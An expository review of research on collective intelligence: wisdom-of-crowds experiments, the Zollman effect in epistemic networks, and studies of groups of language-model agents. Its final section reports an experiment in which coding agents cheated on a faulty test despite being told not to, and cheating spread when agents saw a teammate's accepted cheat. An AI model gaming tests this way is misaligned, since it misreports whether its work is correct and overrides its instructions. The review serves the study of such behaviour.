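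Most estimates were too low, but a few were enormous. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the first estimates averaged 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured the crowd's opinion by the geometric mean, which averages the estimates on a logarithmic scale and so gives huge guesses less weight. The geometric mean of the first estimates for Switzerland was 132.

When students saw others' estimates, their own became much more alike, but the crowd's error did not fall significantly. The truth's position among the twelve ranked estimates moved about one place nearer the edge, and the students became more confident. An outsider asking such a group for advice might trust its close agreement too much.

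The typical student nevertheless became more accurate, because on a logarithmic scale the variance of the estimates fell sharply while the crowd's error stayed about the same. Social influence did, however, make the group's range of opinions less informative.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that a crowd's collective estimate could improve. They placed people in groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of people in a photograph who wore hats. Participants first made an independent estimate, which they could then revise twice. In thirteen decentralised groups, each person saw the average estimate of four contacts. Another thirteen groups were star networks, and eight control groups received no social information.

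| | First estimate | Third estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the mean, decentralised groups | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Error of the mean, control groups | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Average individual error, decentralised groups | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Average individual error, control groups | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations of the first estimates. The mean's error fell in twelve of the thirteen decentralised groups, but only by about a tenth.

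Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to more accurate people revising their estimates less, which gives them more weight in the group's mean. This difference held even when people's estimates were equally far from their contacts' average. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 90 and 50. If both move to their mean of 70, the mean doesn't change. If the more accurate person moves only to 80 while the other moves to 70, the mean rises to 75.

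In the star networks, the outcome depended on the central person's estimate. When it was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, the mean's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32, but when it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. Choosing the central person by past performance would hardly have helped, because accuracy on one kind of question barely predicted accuracy on another (average correlation below 0.05).

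### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Lorenz and colleagues stressed lost diversity and misplaced confidence, while Becker and colleagues measured the error of the mean and of individuals. The crowd's error also fell slightly in Zurich, especially among students who saw the group average. Lorenz and colleagues attributed this to the few enormous guesses, which raised the average that students saw and pulled the mostly low estimates up toward the truth.

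The same pull toward the mean can improve the median. In 21 of 24 counting tasks in Becker and colleagues' decentralised groups, the mean was on the same side of the median as the truth, so participants who moved toward the mean would tend to bring the median closer to the truth. This may not happen on questions where the first estimates are distributed differently.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) argues that the starting distribution can reverse the effect of centralisation. Suppose the truth is 100, ninety-nine people guess exactly that, and one guesses 10,000. The mean is 199. If centralisation gives one random person half the influence and leaves the other half with the mean, the group's estimate is about 150 in 99 cases out of 100, which is closer to the truth than the mean, and about 5,100 in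 the remaining case.

With centralisation, the average error is still 99, the same as without it, because rare, very large errors offset the frequent improvements. Almaatouq and colleagues' theoretical measure counts how often a centralised estimate is closer to the truth, and they acknowledge that a different measure can change the ranking. A group that must avoid even occasional huge errors may still prefer equal influence, or could use the median.

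They also reanalysed four published experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. Centralised influence gave lower errors when the first estimates had a long tail of high values, while decentralised influence gave lower errors when the estimates were closer to a normal distribution. The analysis treats a group's average before any discussion as its most decentralised estimate, so it partly compares discussion with no discussion, rather than two networks in which people talk.

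Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. The experiments support this in that a central person can shift a whole group's estimates. Whether this makes them more accurate depends on that person's estimate and the group's initial errors.

### Sharing evidence instead of opinions

Averaging can work well for pooling measurements of a quantity, but it works badly for combining separate arguments for a yes-or-no claim. Suppose three agents start at 0.5, and each makes a different observation that favours the claim by four to one. Each now believes the claim with probability 0.8, and averaging their beliefs still gives 0.8. If they share the observations instead, the odds become 64 to 1 and each agent's belief rises to about 0.98.

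Hahn, Assaad and Burton (2024), in *Opinion Averaging versus Argument Exchange*, compared simulated agents who averaged their beliefs with agents who passed on evidence. Each agent started with a few of nine possible pieces of evidence. In one example, the complete evidence supported a belief of 0.965. After ten steps, the agents who averaged had a mean belief of 0.64, while those who exchanged evidence were close to 0.965. Across 800 starting distributions, the best-supported belief was often more extreme than any agent's first belief, so no weighted average of those beliefs could have reached it.

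Sharing all the evidence is best when the amount of evidence is fixed. But scientists also decide what to test next, and they rarely spend time on a method they think is inferior. If a group agrees too early, it may stop collecting the evidence that would have corrected it.

### The Zollman effect

This danger is easiest to see in a model that the economists Bala and Goyal introduced in 1998 and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later simulated. Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, illustrate it with doctors who can prescribe an old drug, A, or a new one, B. They know that A cures half of all patients. B in fact cures a share of 0.5 + d, but as far as they know, it may cure only 0.5 − d. The model then works as follows:

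1. Each doctor starts with a random credence between 0 and 1 that B is better.
2. Doctors whose credence is above 0.5 give B to a fixed number of patients. The others prescribe A, which tells them nothing about B.
3. Doctors see their own results and those of their contacts, and update their credences by Bayes' rule.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until every credence is above 0.99 or none is above 0.5.

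Each cure with B multiplies a doctor's odds that B is better by (0.5 + d)/(0.5 − d), and each failure divides them by the same number. With d = 0.001, a doctor who starts with a credence of 0.503 and sees B cure 30 of 64 patients ends with a credence of 0.499 and abandons the better drug. If no one else is using B, no one will produce further evidence about it.

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, compared three networks. In a cycle, each agent has two neighbours. A wheel adds a central agent linked to everyone, and in a complete network each agent is linked to all the others. Agents in the cycle settled on the better method most often but took the longest. Those in the complete network were the fastest and least reliable, and those in the wheel came in between. The lower reliability of densely connected groups is known as the Zollman effect.

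A calculation shows where the effect comes from. If each result is only weak evidence, a doctor who works alone and starts with credence c > 0.5 will at some point abandon B with probability (1 − c)/c. For c = 0.6 this is 67%, and for c = 0.9 it is 11%. In a complete network, all doctors see the same results, so their credences rise and fall together. The whole group gives up B when its most optimistic member does. With n random starting credences, this happens with probability

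(1 − 2^(1−n)) / (n − 1)

If the doctors work alone instead, their results are independent. Each doctor has a probability of ln 2, about 69%, of either never trying B or eventually abandoning it, so the probability that all n do so is (ln 2)^n. If at least one doctor keeps using B long enough to become nearly certain that it is better, the group can start sharing results and everyone will learn the truth. The table shows how often a group ends with the better drug.

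| Doctors | Share all results from the start | Work alone for a long time, then share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 67% |
| 6 | 81% | 89% |
| 10 | 89% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 99% | over 99.9% |

A cycle should fall between these extremes, since agents see their neighbours' unlucky results but not those of distant agents. As on rugged problems, the benefit comes from transient diversity, which here keeps an unlucky run of results from stopping all the research at once.

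Research on peptic ulcers may be an example. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Others revived it in the 1980s, and it turned out to be right for most ulcers. If the negative result had spread less widely, more researchers might have kept looking for bacteria.

### How general the effect is

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor object in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that the effect appears only for small groups and hard problems. In the table, too, the advantage of working apart depends on group size. It is largest for groups of about eight and falls to one percentage point for a hundred doctors, because a large group almost always includes someone optimistic enough to persist through a run of bad results.

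The difficulty of the problem matters at least as much. If each doctor treats 1,000 patients per round and B has a 50.1% chance of curing each one, B cures fewer than half of a doctor's patients in about 46% of rounds. If the chance is 60%, this happens less than once in a billion rounds. Everyone then learns the truth as soon as a single doctor tries B, and restricting communication only delays this. Ten doctors would fail only if none of them started with a credence above 0.5, which happens once in 1,024 cases.

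One reply is that communities need the most help with hard problems, since they solve easy ones under almost any arrangement. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it does little to support a policy of hiding results. Nobody can be sure in advance that a problem is hard enough for the policy to help, and slower decisions harm patients.

A group can also preserve diversity without limiting communication. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman found that strong initial beliefs can preserve diversity as a sparse network does. By the formula above, a doctor who starts at 0.99 has a 1% chance of ever giving up B. But when agents had both strong beliefs and few contacts, they could keep disagreeing indefinitely, so the truth never spread. In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (2024), Gabriel and O'Connor similarly found that a moderate tendency to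 disregard contrary evidence often helps a group, while a strong one can harm it.

A more direct remedy is for some doctors to keep testing a drug they doubt. Evidence about B then keeps accumulating, and a connected group that shares honest results will eventually find that B is better. A funding body could achieve this by paying for a few trials of unpopular methods. Individual doctors have little reason to volunteer, since their patients would receive what looks like the worse treatment.

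Agents can also preserve disagreement by distrusting one another's reports, sometimes with good reason. Ball and colleagues had some agents report made-up results and others report the opposite of what they saw. The honest agents knew how many reporters were unreliable but not which ones. They either took every report at face value or set their confidence in each report equal to the share of agents who were reliable. Ball and colleagues found that choosing between these strategies meant trading accuracy against speed.

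These simulations used complete networks of 64 agents with d = 0.001. When all reports were honest, 90% of runs had reached a verdict after 657 steps. When only a quarter of agents were reliable and the rest reversed their results, fewer than a quarter of runs had done so, and the average report made B look worse than A. Slower communication can limit how many agents receive such reports, but it can't make them good evidence.

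### Learning many facts from occasional evidence

Agents can also stop looking because they think they already know the answer. This happens in the model in *The Impact of Network Connectivity on Collective Learning*, which has 100 agents and 100 propositions. An agent can believe a proposition, disbelieve it or be unsure, and all agents start unsure about everything. An unsure answer counts as half an error, so the average error starts at 0.5.

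Evidence, which reaches each agent with probability r per step, concerns a random proposition that the agent is unsure about. The agent adopts whatever the evidence indicates, which may be wrong. The one linked pair that merges its beliefs at each step treats every proposition as follows:

- If they agree, nothing changes.
- If one is unsure, it adopts the other's answer.
- If one believes the proposition and the other disbelieves it, both become unsure and start looking for evidence again.

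Agents never recheck an answer they are sure of, so only a conflict with another agent can expose an error. The agents are arranged in a ring, each linked to its k nearest neighbours. When evidence was always right, every network reached the truth, and those with more links got there faster. When evidence was wrong 10% to 40% of the time, complete networks, in which every agent is linked to every other, very often ended with larger errors than sparser ones.

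The reason may be how quickly an answer spreads. With r = 0.01, evidence on any one proposition arrives about once every 100 steps. In a complete network, an unopposed answer takes about 510 steps on average to reach all 100 agents, and the population receives only about five pieces of evidence on that proposition in that time. If the first one or two are wrong, the error can reach nearly everyone before enough contrary evidence arrives. On a ring where each agent has two neighbours, spreading takes about 5,000 steps, which leaves time for about fifty pieces of evidence.

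The sparsest network was not always the best. With r = 0.01 and evidence that was wrong 20% of the time, the average error was 0.081 when agents had two neighbours and 0.027 when they had ten. When each agent on the ring has only two neighbours, a group of adjacent agents who share a false belief meets outsiders only at its two ends, so the error probably takes longer to correct. Agents with ten neighbours meet more agents who disagree with them, but an error still cannot spread quickly through the population.

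Long-range links removed much of this advantage. Redirecting each link to a random agent with a probability of 10% raised the error for agents with ten links from 0.027 to 0.085. Redirecting every link raised it to 0.162, six times the original figure, although the number of links had not changed. For agents with two links, redirecting every link raised the error from 0.081 to 0.130.

Greater accuracy took more time. When evidence was wrong 30% of the time and r was 0.01 or less, populations with fewer than 50 links per agent had not settled after 10,000 steps, whereas better-connected ones settled in under 3,000. A group with a deadline might therefore accept more errors to reach agreement sooner.

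More frequent evidence removes most of this conflict. With r = 0.5 or more, the population always learned the truth as long as evidence was right more often than wrong, because contrary evidence arrives before an early mistake can spread far. Extra links then bring the population to a stable state sooner, but links beyond about twenty per agent save no more time.

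## Experiments with groups of language models

Researchers can run the same discussion among language models twice and change only one member's evidence, which they can't do with people. They decide which answer is true, write everything an agent sees into its prompt, and can ask the same agent the same question hundreds of times. Many of these experiments use small or older models because large groups are expensive to run, so their exact percentages may not hold for the newest models.

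Language models are also less independent than people are. Most experiments use copies of a single model, and mixing models helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

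*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations among people are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the errors of every pair of forecasters have correlation ρ, the typical error of their average forecast is at least √ρ times that of a single forecaster, however many forecasters there are. This is 88% for ρ = 0.77 and 45% for ρ = 0.2. Shared errors also limit majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

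Discussion alone does not solve this problem. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) modelled agents who debate a question by updating on one another's answers. They proved that an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round, as under neutral copying, and in their experiments it stayed nearly constant. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that this expected belief rises if agents give more weight to confident peers and confidence correlates with being right, so that confidence works as a score. Discussion can also help when each agent holds different evidence.

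### The Flag Game

Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), in *Flag Game*, gave each agent a different piece of a hidden flag and asked which country it belonged to. There were 28 possible flags, and each piece covered one sixteenth of the flag. Some pieces fit only one country, while others fit several or suggest a wrong one. A red-and-white piece of Yemen's flag, for example, could come from Austria's. The agents communicated in one of three ways:

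- Pairwise: one random agent at a time tells another its guess and a one-sentence reason. Agents remember the last eight messages they received.
- Broadcast: in each round, all agents report a guess and then see everyone else's.
- Manager: a manager who sees no part of the flag reads all the reports and decides on a country. The agents see this decision before the next round.

Pavlova and Tanaka ran about 40 pairwise games for each group size, with all agents running GPT-4o. They counted a game as a consensus if at least 85% of agents named the same country, and as a split if no country reached 85% but at least two reached 25%. In the remaining games, the answers were more scattered. The ranges in the table show how the results change with other thresholds.

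| Agents | Consensus on the truth | False consensus | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 8 | 47% | 5–24% | 26–45% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 32 | 42–47% | 0% | 32–55% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–59% |

Average accuracy was highest with 16 agents. Groups of four agreed on the truth as often as groups of 16, so the larger groups were probably more accurate because they more often split instead of agreeing on a wrong answer, and some agents in a split group still have the right answer. With 40 games per group size, the exact size at which accuracy peaks is uncertain, but the fall in false consensus is too large to be due to chance. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews studies of human groups in which adding members also helps only up to a point.

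In the model of doctors testing a new drug, larger groups also fall into false agreement less often, but there the doctors who persist keep collecting evidence and eventually convince the rest. Agents in the Flag Game never see more of the flag, so those with a misleading piece get no new observations to correct them.

Accuracy depended heavily on how agents were instructed to use other agents' reports. In groups of eight using broadcast, Pavlova and Tanaka varied the prompt in five steps, from relying mostly on one's own evidence to treating others' guesses as strong evidence. The share of agents who ended with the right country rose from 0.54 to 0.81. This fits the bounded-confidence simulations with noisy evidence, in which listening to many others improved accuracy. But in pairwise games with 16 GPT-4o agents, accuracy was highest when agents were told to give messages only somewhat more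 weight than their own evidence, and fell when they were told to give them more. This may be because an agent who hears one speaker at a time can hear several mistaken ones in a row.

In broadcast games, teams that mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone. The two models were about equally accurate on their own but made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong answers usually fit the piece it saw, while GPT-5.4 more often named countries that didn't fit it. In games with a manager, with the same observers, accuracy was 0.57 when GPT-5.4 was the manager and about 0.48 when GPT-4o was. As in the star networks of people, the result depended heavily on the participant at the centre.

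Pavlova and Tanaka also replayed games with one agent's piece of evidence replaced by a decisive one. In a group of eight, giving the decisive piece to one agent raised accuracy from 25% to 100%, but giving it to another agent that had started with an identical piece raised accuracy by only 13 percentage points. The first agent's messages could reach the others sooner. These were single games. A larger test showed that new evidence has less effect in larger groups. Replacing one in every eight pieces raised accuracy by 40 points in groups of eight and by about 17 points in groups of 128.

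### Why large groups split

To explain these results, Pavlova and Tanaka use a model with two answers, the truth and one rival. A share f_T of the agents have evidence for the truth and never abandon it. A share f_R have evidence for the rival and never abandon that. The remaining share, f_0, are undecided and copy random speakers, accepting the truth with probability q_T when they hear it and the rival with probability q_R. If x is the share of undecided agents who currently hold the truth, it changes at the rate

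f_T·q_T·(1 − x) − f_R·q_R·x + f_0·(q_T − q_R)·x·(1 − x)

The first term comes from committed supporters of the truth, and the second from committed supporters of the rival answer. The third is the familiar selection term, s·a(1 − a), which comes from undecided agents copying one another and may favour either answer.

When nobody is committed and q_T = q_R, only neutral copying remains. Tanaka (2026) had studied this case in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* and described the resulting consensus as a lottery, which a small bias in copying can override. Suppose a group starts evenly divided and undecided agents accept the truth 35% more readily than the rival. The model's formula then gives a 65% chance of agreeing on the truth with 4 agents and a 92% chance with 16. If the bias favours the rival to the same degree, these chances fall to 35% and 8%.

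Group size also determines which kinds of committed agents are present. The table uses values from one of Pavlova and Tanaka's illustrations, in which about 29% of pieces commit an agent to the truth and 16% to the rival.

| Agents | Nobody committed | Committed only to the truth | Committed only to the rival | Both kinds present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 41% | 16% | 34% |
| 8 | 1% | 25% | 5% | 69% |
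| 16 | under 0.1% | 6% | 0.4% | 93% |

If all committed agents support the same answer, the group eventually agrees on it. If some support the truth and others a wrong answer, neither side can convert the other, and the group stays divided. Under neutral copying, the average share of agents who hold the truth is then f_T/(f_T + f_R), or about 65% if the group reflects these proportions. A majority vote would still give the right answer, although about a third of the agents would be wrong.

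The model therefore explains why false consensus becomes rarer and splits more common, but it explains the peak in accuracy less well. With a fixed mix of evidence and neutral copying, average accuracy never falls as groups grow. A peak appears only when Pavlova and Tanaka enter the mix of evidence they measured in each game, and then it occurs at 32 agents instead of 16.

They also tested the assumption that agents hold on to decisive evidence, by giving single agents a memory of eight messages, some of them false. When the agent's own piece fit only the right country, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it up more often as the number of false messages rose, so the assumption does not hold for every model.

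### Searching a map together

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) repeated Mason and Watts's experiment, in which groups of 16 people searched a map for high payoffs, but replaced the people with agents running gpt-oss-120b. They used the eight original networks and 60 new maps of 101 × 101 squares at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 480 games for each type of agent. They compared the results with data from people in the original experiment and with two search programs that estimate the whole map from the same observations.

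Agents' first guess was the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, so a group of 16 learned the payoff of only one square from its first guesses. Adding one sentence telling agents to choose their first guess at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100, while the choice of network changed it by less than 3 points.

In the table, an agent counts as copying if its guess is within three squares of a neighbour's previous guess.

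| | Copying rate | Average distance between agents in the last round | Correlation between an agent's copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 77% | 2–3 squares | 0.25 |
| Language models with a random start | 86% | 2–3 squares | 0.42 |
| People | 54% | 10 squares | 0.69 |
| Search programs | 74–75% | 2–3 squares | 0.87–0.90 |

He and colleagues conclude that the language models tended to copy positions without much regard to payoff. Their measure also counts an agent as copying when it stays beside its neighbours, so it cannot fully separate copying from staying put. Frequent copying does not by itself explain the language models' lower success rate, because the search programs copied about as often and found the top of the map in 91% to 99% of games, compared with 25% to 54% for the language models and 62% to 76% for those with a random start.

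For language models with a random start, each additional step in a network's average path length lowered the average payoff by about 1.4 points. This supports Mason and Watts's finding that efficient networks do better. With the default start, the network had no clear effect. By the last round, it had no clear effect with either start, because most agents had gathered in one region within a few rounds and could learn little new from their neighbours.

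Inefficient networks did no better than efficient ones on difficult maps, contrary to Lazer and Friedman's prediction. As in the original experiment, however, agents could jump to any square instead of searching in small steps.

### Being exposed to a peer and being influenced by one

DeGroot's model assumes that agents use everything they hear, each opinion according to its weight. Language models may receive a message and make little use of it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, therefore distinguish how much agent i hears from agent j from how much j influences i. They multiply i's exposure to j by j's social power, which is high if influential agents pay attention to j. The result is a score s_ij, and j's influence on i is

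C_ij = s_ij^(1/β) / Σ_k s_ik^(1/β)

The parameter β is the width of attention. Suppose an agent hears three peers with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, their shares of influence are 50%, 30% and 20%. With β = 0.3, attention narrows and the shares become 81%, 15% and 4%. With β = 3, they are about 39%, 33% and 29%.

These influences replace the fixed weights in DeGroot's model. Liu and colleagues proved that if attention is narrow enough and one agent dominates everyone else's scores, the group's consensus is no more accurate than the average of eight independent agents, however large the group. Wide attention removes this limit, but it makes all agents equally influential only if they have the same number of contacts and attention is mutual. In a star network, the central agent still has too much influence for the network to meet Golub and Jackson's condition for an accurate consensus.

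Liu and colleagues tested the model mainly with agents running Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, each of 24 agents held a different clue to a problem, and the researchers put a confident agent with the wrong answer at the centre. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points in this task and by 61 points in Werewolf, a game in which 16 agents try to identify a hidden liar. The collapse under narrow attention also occurred with Llama 3.1 8B.

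They also tried a remedy that leaves attention narrow but reduces an agent's influence whenever it receives more than an equal share of the group's attention. Over several rounds, accuracy in the clue task rose from 0.10 to 0.61. In Werewolf, which had fewer rounds, it rose only from 0.05 to 0.18.

Liu and colleagues' program calculated each peer's influence on an agent and showed the agent only the peers who together made up 90% of that influence. The results therefore show what happens when agents see a few prominent peers or many, but not how narrow the models' own attention is. A separate test with numerical estimates supports DeGroot's rule more directly. The weighted averages that the theory predicted accounted for 74% of the variation in the groups' estimates.

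### Conventions and shared posts

Network shape can also matter when there is no truth to find. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that try to agree on one of two words. Linked agents meet in pairs, and each chooses a word based on its last five meetings. To simulate up to 100,000 agents, they used the probabilities with which Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 choose each word after every possible history.

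For three of the four models, agents agreed fastest when everyone could meet everyone, and took up to twelve times as long when each had only four contacts. The network rarely changed which word won. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run ended in consensus, and in 40 of these the same word won most runs on every network. The models' biases apparently determined which word won, much as learners' priors do in iterated learning. If one of the words were correct, changing the network would usually affect how soon a group reached its favoured word, whether or not that word was correct.

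Fewer contacts sometimes helped agents agree. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reached consensus when any agent could meet any other, but always did when each had four fixed contacts. In Axelrod's model, by contrast, fewer contacts leave more cultures. The agreement depended on the same agents meeting repeatedly, and disappeared when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every meeting.

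They also measured how many agents who never change their word it takes to overturn an established word. On the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, the median was 3% of the population if these agents had the most contacts, 16% if they were in random positions and 35% if they had the fewest. The best-connected agents thus had the most influence, as in DeGroot's model.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked whether tests of a single agent can predict what a group will do. Agents running mistral:7b decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared the post 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction is the same in both cases,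 so a conformity rule based only on the fraction of contacts who hold a belief cannot describe these agents.

Baumann and Starnini measured these probabilities by asking the model 200 times about each combination of contacts and sharers. Predictions from the full set of measurements closely matched how far posts spread among 1,000 agents. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were often wrong, especially on networks where this number varied widely. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, which made them unusually easy to predict. Researchers would have to measure many more situations to predict agents who exchange reasons and remember them.

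### Copying what passes the test

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that returns the answer the faulty test expects. An automatic check labelled code that passed the tests as accepted and the rest as rejected.

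When agents running gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Among GPT-4.1 agents, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the cheat in any of 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

Most of these models behaved like agents in the selection formula with a negative s, where wrong answers look better than right ones. But the label was only part of the reason they copied. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating by gpt-5.6-luna fell only from 96% to 68%. The cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that their own correct code had failed.

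Cheating also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating spread somewhat further through random links than through clustered ones (34% versus 26%), but Vaid's experiment had little statistical power to detect a difference between networks.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came before the cheat was accepted. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated after a warning.
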